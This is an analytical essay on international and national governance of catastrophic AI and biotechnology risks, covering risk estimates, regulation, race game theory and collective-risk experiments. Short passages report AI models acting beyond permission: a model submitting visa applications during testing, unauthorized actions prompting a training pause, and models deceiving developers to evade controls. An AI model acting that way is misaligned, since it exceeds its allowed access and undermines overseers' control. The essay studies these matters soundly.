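According to Druzin and colleagues, there is no scientific consensus on the probability that AI will cause human extinction, only general agreement that it is above zero. The largest survey of AI researchers, which AI Impacts ran in 2023 with 2,778 participants, found wide disagreement. Depending on how the question was worded, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control was 5 or 10 percent, and between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers put the chance at 10 percent or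 more.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared several dangers in a forecasting tournament in 2022. It recruited specialists in each danger and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on short-term political and economic questions. Both groups estimated the chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and the chance of human extinction. The table gives their median estimates.

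| Danger | Catastrophe: specialists | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: specialists | Extinction: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.1% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.07% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |

The two groups are closest on nuclear war, the danger with the longest history, and furthest apart on extinction from an engineered pathogen, where their estimates differ by a factor of 100. In a population of eight billion, one estimate implies 80 million expected deaths and the other 800,000. Neither group has a record of predicting global catastrophes, since none has happened. The specialists may have chosen their field because they were already worried, and the forecasters' skill at predicting elections may not carry over to events decades away. Participants had months to exchange arguments and could win prizes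 for persuading one another, yet the two groups ended the tournament almost as far apart on AI as they began.

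## What national regulation can and cannot reach

When specialists and forecasters disagree by a factor of 100 about a danger, each government has to rely on its own judgment. It has strong powers to enforce that judgment on laboratories and companies in its own territory, but few over those elsewhere.

### What a state can do alone

*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (Berman, 2026), a review of the law on synthetic DNA and RNA, describes the main national tools. The most direct is licensing. In the United States, for example, nobody may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens without registering with the government. A regulator can attach conditions to a license, send inspectors to check that they are met and shut down a laboratory that ignores them. Licensing is well suited to preventing catastrophes because it applies before anything has gone wrong.

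Liability applies only after harm occurs, but companies that expect to pay for the harm they cause have a reason to be careful. Courts can also hear cases about new technologies without waiting for a new law. OpenAI, for instance, faces a class action over a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The plaintiffs argue that the incident being autonomous is not a sufficient defense, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

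Liability deters companies least when the possible harm is greatest, because a company can't pay more than it has. A company with assets of $10 billion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay for only a thousandth of it. Berman adds that the victims of a synthetic pathogen might be unable to trace it to a supplier, and that courts are reluctant to hold a supplier responsible for someone else's crime.

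Governments can also use export controls to stop dangerous goods and data from leaving the country. These controls don't affect buyers at home, and if only some countries have them, foreign buyers can order from the others. Governments can require publicly funded researchers to buy only from careful suppliers. They can also bar companies from selling in the country until they meet safety rules, which can change what foreign companies do without a treaty.

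### Where the law stops

None of these tools allows a government to inspect a laboratory in another country without that country's consent. A state can sometimes prosecute its own citizens for what they do abroad, but it usually needs the other government's help to gather evidence or stop the work.

Strict rules can also push an activity out of a national regulator's reach through regulatory arbitrage, which means moving the activity to the jurisdiction with the laxest rules. A company might relocate, or its customers might order from a foreign competitor. Governments that fear losing an industry this way may decide not to regulate it at all. Berman gives this fear as one reason countries hesitate to impose rules on DNA suppliers, though she provides better evidence of the fear than of any actual loss of business. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes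 a similar worry among AI regulators, who want to hold developers accountable without driving innovation offshore.

A government's own secret programs are another gap, because the regulator may answer to the people who run them. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin did not admit until 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Laws can also exempt such work openly. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

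### Too early and too late

Even where a law applies, it may come at the wrong time. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to control while few people use it, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission of the early 1900s that thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

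Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people could still correct or abandon if they turned out badly. This advice suits roads and power stations, but people might be unable to correct a technology that copies itself. The dilemma is milder when scientists can predict a danger from theory, as they did with mirror bacteria. It is more serious for AI, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

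The pacing problem is the gap that opens when technology changes faster than the law. Unlike Collingridge's difficulty, which was a lack of knowledge, it would exist even if legislators knew exactly what the dangers were. They would still have to draft a bill, win a majority, set up an agency and give companies time to comply. Mengesha points out that the institutions for nuclear safety and pandemics developed over decades, partly through learning by doing, and doubts that this will be possible with AI.

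Legislators can reduce the gap by giving an agency broad powers and letting it update the details. Official guidance is even quicker to issue, but companies are free to ignore it.

### The unilateralist's curse

A further problem arises even if every country has a competent and honest regulator. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their model, several people can each take an action that affects everyone. Each person's estimate of the action's net benefit is the true value plus a random error, and anyone whose estimate is above zero goes ahead. The action therefore happens if the most optimistic estimate is above zero. As the number of people grows, the largest error is likely to grow too, so a harmful action becomes more likely even though nobody wants to do harm.

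In 1939, Leo Szilard asked other physicists not to publish measurements suggesting that a chain reaction in uranium was possible. Several agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published its results, which ended the secrecy for everyone. Two German chemists wrote to their country's war office about nuclear explosives that April, within days of the team's second paper.

National regulators are in the same position when an activity could cause a global catastrophe. Suppose an activity is in fact too dangerous to allow, and 20 regulators assess it independently. If each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly permitting it, the chance that at least one does so is

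1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent.

If 20 countries regulate a dangerous technology separately and one regulator mistakenly permits it, developers could work in that country. The regulator that most underestimated the danger would then have decided for all 20. To bring the chance that at least one regulator makes this mistake down to 5 percent, each would have to reduce its own chance of error to about a quarter of 1 percent.

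If the activity needed the approval of a majority, at least 11 regulators would have to make the same mistake, which would have about a one in two billion chance of happening if they erred independently. Real regulators read the same studies and consult the same experts, so their mistakes would overlap. The chance of at least one wrong permission would then be lower than 64 percent, and the chance of a wrong majority would be much higher than one in two billion. If all 20 always judged alike, both chances would be 5 percent.

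The risk of global catastrophe weakens Lerner's case for independent national judgment, because independence also makes it more likely that some regulator will miss a danger, and a dangerous technology can be developed if even one country permits it. A regulator that forbids a safe technology does much less damage, because people elsewhere can still develop it. A single global regulator would not have this bias toward permission, but it could wrongly keep a useful technology from everyone.

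Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position be less willing to act alone than their own judgment suggests, for instance by deferring to the majority. A cautious regulator could follow this advice by asking why the others had refused, but a government that expected large profits from the activity would have little reason to do so.

### Synthetic DNA

Researchers can order DNA from companies that build it from a digital sequence. Medicine and agriculture depend on this service, but it could also help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Suppliers can reduce the risk by screening orders. They compare the requested sequence with lists of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and if there is a match, they check whether the customer has a legitimate use for the material. Suppliers are well placed to do this because they see an order before the material exists.

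Berman found that as of April 2026 no country had a law requiring suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen all their orders. Some laws require screening indirectly. In the United States, both the supplier and the customer must register with the government if an order contains material from a restricted pathogen, so the supplier needs to know whether it does. Exporters in many countries have to identify controlled sequences before they can get a license. Most other screening is voluntary. The United States published the first government guidance in 2010 and broadened it in 2023, and Britain issued its own in 2024. Canada and France have extended their laws to synthetic material without telling suppliers how to screen. Most governments have done much less. In a 2021 index of 195 countries, more than 100 had no legal framework for biosecurity, and about 40 others had only a very limited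 one.

The United States has relied mainly on conditions attached to public funding. Since April 2025, federally funded researchers have had to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen. By one estimate, federally funded organizations make up about three-quarters of American customers, so this condition covers much of the market without a general mandate, though it doesn't cover purely private buyers. Rules can also lag. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to replace the policy by that August, but they had not done so when Berman wrote.

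Industry has filled part of the gap. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen both orders and customers. Its 36 members now hold about 80 percent of the world market and include GenScript, based in China. Members have reputations to protect, but nobody can legally compel them to comply, and tests have shown that some do not screen consistently.

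The other 20 percent of the market is another weakest-link problem, because a determined attacker would look for a supplier that doesn't screen orders. A single unregulated supplier could therefore undo much of the benefit of screening by the others. Screening 80 percent of the market would catch about 80 percent of suspicious orders only if buyers chose suppliers at random. Screening still stops careless or poorly informed buyers and makes an attack harder to prepare. It will become less effective as more laboratories buy their own DNA synthesizers, which is why Church and Hughes wanted to register the machines.

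Some suppliers would welcome a legal mandate to screen, because it would impose the same costs on their competitors and give them a legal basis for asking customers awkward questions. Governments have hesitated mainly because of the cost. Screening requires software and expert staff, which become a greater burden on small companies as the price of DNA falls. California's legislature passed a screening bill that could have influenced suppliers far beyond the state, but the governor vetoed it. He cited the expense and doubted that a patchwork of state and federal rules was the best way to deal with "an issue of international magnitude." His point about patchworks is sound, but no government would act first if they all reasoned this way.

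The EU, New Zealand and the US Congress were all considering mandatory screening when Berman's review appeared. She concludes that the best solution would be a binding international agreement with common technical standards, but that countries with large biotechnology industries should not wait for one.

### Frontier AI

As of December 2026, no US federal law specifically regulated the safety of frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that were then before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones.

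| Proposal | Who would test models | Other main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Government approval before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards, liability for unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on the growth of capabilities |

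The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three because its tests would also apply before a company used a model internally. It is also the only one that addresses the pacing problem directly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, could require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds, which would slow the technology down. But only one Republican backs the draft.

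States have moved faster: California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in 2025, and New York has the RAISE Act. SB 53 was a milder successor to a bill that would have made developers liable for harm, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment reported that SB 53's sponsor concentrated on transparency and on protecting employees who report dangers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares both state laws with an early federal draft. Unlike the draft, the state laws count it as a safety incident if a model deceives its developers to evade their controls. They also limit catastrophic risk to deaths, injuries or damage from a "single incident." The draft had no such limit, which could exclude harm that builds up over many smaller events.

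The federal draft of June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed on a four-point plan for internal controls and independent audits. Trump called the plan "morally binding." Duball reports that the government announced no way to enforce it and that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

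Within two weeks, the administration went further. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website during testing, none of which went through. The White House task force on AI then declared that companies must report and fix such incidents, but specified no penalties, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

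In early December, the companies that had signed the September agreement accepted their first deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They promised to hire external auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027, but no date was set for the auditors to finish. The government secured these commitments in little more than two months, far faster than Congress could have passed a law, but a company that broke them would face no defined legal penalty.

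The EU has binding rules on AI, but they have taken years to put in place. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, classifying uses of AI by risk. The technology changed during the negotiations. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that legislators later added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models only from August 2, 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must now address dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. The EU has postponed its rules for some high-risk uses until December 2027, and for high-risk AI built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues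 that these changes, which supporters presented as a simplification, were mostly cosmetic and only bought time. Raposo thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems.

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Most had suitable institutions, but fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

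### Legislation against the pace of AI

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. At that rate, each year of delay allows roughly as much progress on such tasks as two years did earlier.

| Step | Calendar time | Equivalent at the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from first draft to introduction | 7 weeks | 14 weeks |
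| SAFE AI Act, from passage until most measures apply | 18 months | 3 years |
| A new law as slow as the EU's rules on general-purpose models, from proposal to enforcement | About 5 years | About 10 years |

The seven weeks were fast for Congress, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong. But introducing a bill is only an early step. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

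The comparison is rough, because the estimate is for one company and the pace may change. If METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 for the speed-up is right, the SAFE AI Act's 18 months would be equivalent to between 20 months and more than four years. Faster progress on well-defined tasks also doesn't mean that the danger grows at the same rate. But even the lowest figure would give companies time to release several generations of models before most of the rules applied. The draft partly allows for this by giving the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt dangerous work almost immediately. These powers could matter more than the detailed standards if officials recognized an emergency in time.

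### Exporting rules through large markets

Defenders of national regulation can reply that rules made for a few large markets can spread to much of the world. A company that has to meet European standards to sell in Europe may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect." One example is the EU's data protection law, which changed how companies around the world handle personal information.

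Rules can also spread without a direct threat to sales. The Australia Group's 42 members coordinate export controls on materials for biological and chemical weapons. The group's guidelines are not binding, yet non-members such as Singapore have aligned their controls with them.

Regulation in one market is most likely to shape products sold elsewhere when that market is too valuable to give up, the government can check compliance, and companies find it impractical to have different standards for different countries. Frontier AI meets these conditions fairly well. Training a model is expensive, so a developer has good reason to build one that it can sell in every large market. The EU can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Ziosi (2026),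 in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in applying its state law SB 53 to affect AI governance around the world.

A developer can withhold a model from a market with strict rules or release it there later. Rules on sales also do little to control a model that a company keeps for its own research, and such a model could be dangerous before anyone buys it.

Under the Biotech Act that the European Commission proposed in December 2025, anyone selling listed synthetic DNA sequences or DNA synthesizers in the EU would have to verify the customer's identity and legitimate need, refuse suspicious orders and report them. This would apply to foreign suppliers too, and most large ones would probably comply because they want European customers. But a supplier could screen only its European orders, since it's easy to check each order separately. To prevent this, the EU would have to make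 market access conditional on screening customers worldwide.

Market power has no effect on a supplier that doesn't need the large markets, or on a secret military laboratory or a terrorist group, which has nothing to sell. It also has limited effect between the largest powers. The EU can make an American company change a product, but it can't force the United States or China to give up a program it considers vital to its security.

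## Whether states will restrain themselves together

The largest powers can't force one another to give up a dangerous program, so restraint between them has to be voluntary. Whether they hold back depends largely on what each could gain by going ahead alone. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others do, distinguish two kinds of race that look alike but need different remedies.

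### Two kinds of race

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by going ahead, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both hold back than if they both go ahead. The table shows invented payoffs for two countries, A and B, deciding whether to develop a dangerous technology. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
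| A goes ahead | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state B holds back, state A gets a payoff of 4 by going ahead and 3 by holding back. If B goes ahead, A gets 1 by going ahead and 0 by holding back. B faces the same choice, so both go ahead and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

An assurance game is a situation in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will hold back only if it trusts the other to do so. The same race becomes an assurance game if the technology is dangerous enough. Suppose that going ahead carries a 50 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both countries with nothing. The expected payoff of going ahead then falls by half:

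| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A goes ahead | 2, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

A now prefers to hold back if B does. But if A expected B to go ahead, A would too, because it would get half a point instead of nothing. Mutual restraint and an all-out race are both stable, and which one happens depends on trust. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will is more than one in three.

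In an assurance game, governments mainly have to convince each other that they will hold back, so talks, inspections and public promises may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government would want to cheat even if it were certain that its rival would hold back, so an agreement also needs penalties or rewards. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026), the political scientist Robert Jervis analyzed arms races as both kinds of game in 1978. Dasdan argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma as long as developers gain more by going ahead whatever the others do.

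That depends on how dangerous governments think the technology is. In the example, going ahead alone is worth 4 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of disaster. The prisoner's dilemma therefore becomes an assurance game once *p* exceeds 25 percent. A government that thought disaster much worse than falling behind would reach that threshold at a lower probability.

Governments may also disagree about the danger. Suppose A puts the chance of disaster at 50 percent and B puts it at 5 percent. B expects 3.8 from going ahead alone, which is more than 3, so it goes ahead whatever A does. A can foresee this and goes ahead too, even though it believes the race has an even chance of ending in disaster. Specialists and forecasters disagree by more than a factor of ten about some of these dangers, so this could easily happen.

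Countries that deal with each other repeatedly can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. Dasdan notes that theorists have proved this for players who are patient enough and can detect and punish cheating well enough. Suppose each country in the first table holds back until the other goes ahead, and after that never holds back again. A country that cheats gains one point in that round and loses two in every later round. Holding back is worthwhile if each round has at least a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. Arms control fits this pattern fairly well, because a country can answer new missiles with missiles of its own. A race to superintelligence may not, because the first to finish might gain a permanent lead.

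### A model of an AI race

Countries in a race can also choose how careful to be. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and calculated how much safety each would give up for speed. They made four main assumptions:

- Each of *n* teams has a random level of capability between 0 and *μ*.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.
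- The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The "enmity" *e* is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins, and 1 if it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A high *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

The solution is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or 1 (complete safety) if that is more than 1. With more rivals, a team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by being careless.

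Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
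| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Having five teams instead of two makes the race more dangerous in every column. But more teams can slightly reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. If *μ* is 4 and *e* is 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

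The model's most surprising result is that the race becomes more dangerous when all the teams know one another's capability. The leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, so a leader with a close rival takes large risks. This is weaker evidence against letting rivals inspect one another than it seems, because the teams in the model learn only how capable their rivals are and have no way to make an agreement. An inspector could confirm that a rival was holding back, which is the information they need in an assurance game. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

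The model has a single race in which only the winner can cause a disaster, so its percentages are not forecasts. The model is better evidence for the direction of the effects. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing the number of rivals by merging teams, and reducing enmity by sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims.

### Experiments on avoiding a shared disaster

Unlike people, the teams in the model calculate perfectly. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested how groups of people behave when they have to cooperate to prevent a loss. They gave each of six players €40, and in each of ten rounds a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they lost all of it with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the version of the game.

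A player who gave a fair share of €20 could keep the other €20. In a group that gave nothing, a player would keep an average of €4 in the 90 percent version, €20 in the 50 percent version and €36 in the 10 percent version. Giving therefore clearly made sense only in the 90 percent version. Even in that version, only about half of the groups reached the target, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated it.

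In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* (2012), Abou Chakra and Traulsen point out that this game, like an assurance game, has more than one stable outcome. If the others are giving just enough, nobody gains by giving less, but if nobody else gives, one person's money is wasted. Most of Milinski's groups narrowly missed the target, which was the worst possible result because they had paid and still faced the loss. In Abou Chakra and Traulsen's simulations, the players who did best at high risk gave nothing in the first half of the game and their full share in the second. If governments all wait for others to act first, they might act too late.

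Milinski's players knew how much they needed to give, but governments rarely know how much restraint is enough. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested what happens when players don't know how much they need to give. They recruited 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and put them in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid all ten players €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15.

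The threshold was 150 chips in one version. In the other four, after everyone had contributed, a computerized wheel picked it at random from a range centered on 150. Cheap chips could supply only 100, so a group always needed expensive ones to be safe. Before contributing, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

### Why a small uncertainty ended cooperation

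Players cooperated well when the range was 145 to 155, but cooperation collapsed when it was 140 to 160. The choice each player faced explains the difference.

Suppose the other players have given enough for the group to reach the top of the range if you contribute your last expensive chip. Keeping the chip saves you €1 but costs you the €0.05 it would have paid you, so you gain €0.95. But you lose €15 if the threshold is exactly at the top of the range. With 11 possible thresholds from 145 to 155, the chance of this is 1 in 11, so the expected loss is €1.36. That is more than €0.95, so you should contribute. With 21 possible thresholds from 140 to 160, the expected loss is only €0.71, so you should keep the chip.

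| Threshold | Added chance of disaster from keeping one chip | Expected loss | Average group total | Groups sure to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Certain | €15.00 | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 1/11 | €1.36 | 154 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 1/21 | €0.71 | 117 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 1/31 | €0.48 | 113 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
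| 100–200 | 1/101 | €0.15 | 77 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The dividing line is a range of 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. With a narrower range, the players are in something like an assurance game, because each wants to contribute if the others do. With a wider range, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, though the group would still gain by contributing. Contributing an expensive chip costs the group only €0.50 after all ten players receive their €0.05, while keeping it adds an expected group loss of 10 × €15/101, or €1.49, even in the widest range.

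The result for the 145–155 version, four groups out of ten, is better than it may look, because the other six still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding disaster. The range was also very narrow, with ends only about 3 percent above and below 150, although later researchers call it 10 percent uncertainty because it spans ten chips.

Players also kept their promises less often when the incentives were worse. The students in all five versions came from the same university and pledged about 15 chips each on average, but the share who kept their word fell from 98 to 18 percent. In the version with the widest range, most players gave either nothing or exactly ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply.

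Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) reported that uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not reduce cooperation. To cooperate, governments may therefore not need to agree on how many people a catastrophe would kill. They have more reason to cooperate if they know which step would cause it.

Early warnings might reveal where a threshold is before states cross it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested this with 240 people at an Australian university, in 40 groups of six. The game resembled Milinski's, with $40 per player and ten rounds, but players whose group failed always lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After five rounds,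 some of these less informed groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

On average, groups that knew the threshold had a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, compared with 42 percent for groups that never learned more about it. The vague warning did not help (38 percent), while the precise warning raised the chance to 61 percent. With only ten groups of each kind, that improvement could have been luck, but groups with the precise warning did give significantly more in the second half.

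Even these groups were not very cautious. They could have made themselves completely safe by giving $22 per person, but most settled for around $20, and only two of the ten reached the safe total. Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that a warning can help, but countries would need other ways to secure cooperation.

### From student games to rival powers

The players were mostly students, who risked about the price of a meal and would probably never deal with one another again. The experiments therefore can't show how precisely governments would have to know a threshold. They are better evidence for the general mechanism, because cooperation collapsed where the theory had predicted it would.

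Some differences make cooperation easier for governments. Only a few countries can build the most advanced AI, and in Abou Chakra and Traulsen's simulations, smaller groups began contributing at lower levels of risk. Governments can also talk at length. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, communication improved results even in culturally mixed groups, but it had no effect on determined free riders.

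Other differences make cooperation harder for states. A student in the experiments was affected by how much money another kept only through the group's total, but a country may see a rival's gain as its own loss, as the teams with high enmity do in the race model. Because only the total mattered, generous players could also make up for selfish ones, which is impossible in a weakest-link problem, where one laboratory or company can cause the catastrophe by itself. Players could also see exactly what the others had contributed, and governments usually can't. Overall, the games probably make cooperation over engineered pathogens or superintelligence look easier than it would be.

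The threshold problem is also worse for these technologies than for the climate. Scientists can measure how much carbon dioxide is in the air, but there is no agreed unit for measuring an AI's capability, and nobody knows how capable an AI would have to be before its developers lost control of it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

AI companies face similar incentives, and one of them has dropped a promise of restraint. In September 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy that tied stricter safeguards to more capable models. According to PC Gamer, the policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its safety procedures. Anthropic removed that commitment in a new version of the policy on February 24, 2026.

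Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it could not tell whether its models had passed some of the danger thresholds. For example, the models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that it was high. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable governments.

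The first reason closely resembles the problem in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade others to act, but found that its own uncertainty made its case weak.

Competition was another reason. Semafor reports that a company executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*), and the world could become less safe.

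That conclusion also assumes that a careful developer's presence makes the others more careful. Suppose four developers each have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a more careful fifth has a 1 percent chance. If the fifth has no effect on the others, its pause lowers the combined risk from 19.4 percent to 18.5 percent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei claims that there is such an effect, a "Race to the Top" in which good practices at one company attract employees and customers and push competitors to copy them. There is some evidence for this, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one.

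Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers believed the change broke the company's commitments. Some concluded that nobody should rely on safety promises from any AI company. After Amodei's essay, Mowshowitz (2026) added in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company trying to lead a race to the top also encourages others to race toward superintelligence.

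Anthropic's stated reasons fit an assurance game, in which a company would gladly stop if the others did. But a company that wanted to go ahead regardless could give the same reasons, so we can't tell from them which game Anthropic was playing. Anthropic kept the parts of its policy that it could manage. In May 2025 it introduced safeguards against the misuse of its models for biological and chemical weapons, and it says their cost was reasonable. It gave up the pause before reaching the levels at which it expected the requirements to become very hard to meet. The students who bought only the cheap chips behaved similarly.

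Anthropic has shown some restraint since then. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one involving unauthorized actions by a model. One other leading AI company had already revealed such a pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that by November 30 the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

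That day Amodei also announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI. He said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). Häggström called this hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumed, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would reach a critical level after six more generations of models, so six 14-day waits would delay it by 84 days. Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

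These events show that a company can pause briefly on its own when something has visibly gone wrong, but they give little reason to expect a long unilateral halt. A government is in a stronger position because it can apply the same rule to all of its companies, which removes the pressure to race domestic rivals. It would still have to worry about companies abroad.

### Changing the incentives

If a race is a prisoner's dilemma, governments have to change the payoffs before they can expect restraint. One way is to penalize going ahead. In the first table of this section, suppose a country that holds back cuts off trade with a rival that doesn't, and the rival loses 2 points as a result. Going ahead alone then brings 2 points instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. If both go ahead, neither imposes the penalty and both still get 1, so the race becomes an assurance game.

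Barrett and Dannenberg recommend measures such as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions on ozone-depleting chemicals for cases where fear of the disaster is too weak to deter anyone. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest linking trade agreements to climate policy, with tariffs on countries that do too little.

A threat to cut off trade has to be believable, but carrying it out also hurts the country that makes it. A large economy can bear the loss from penalizing a small one, but the United States and China would both lose heavily from a complete break. The penalty must also outweigh what a government expects to gain from the technology. A government that expected the first superintelligence to bring permanent military dominance would probably accept almost any tariff to get it.

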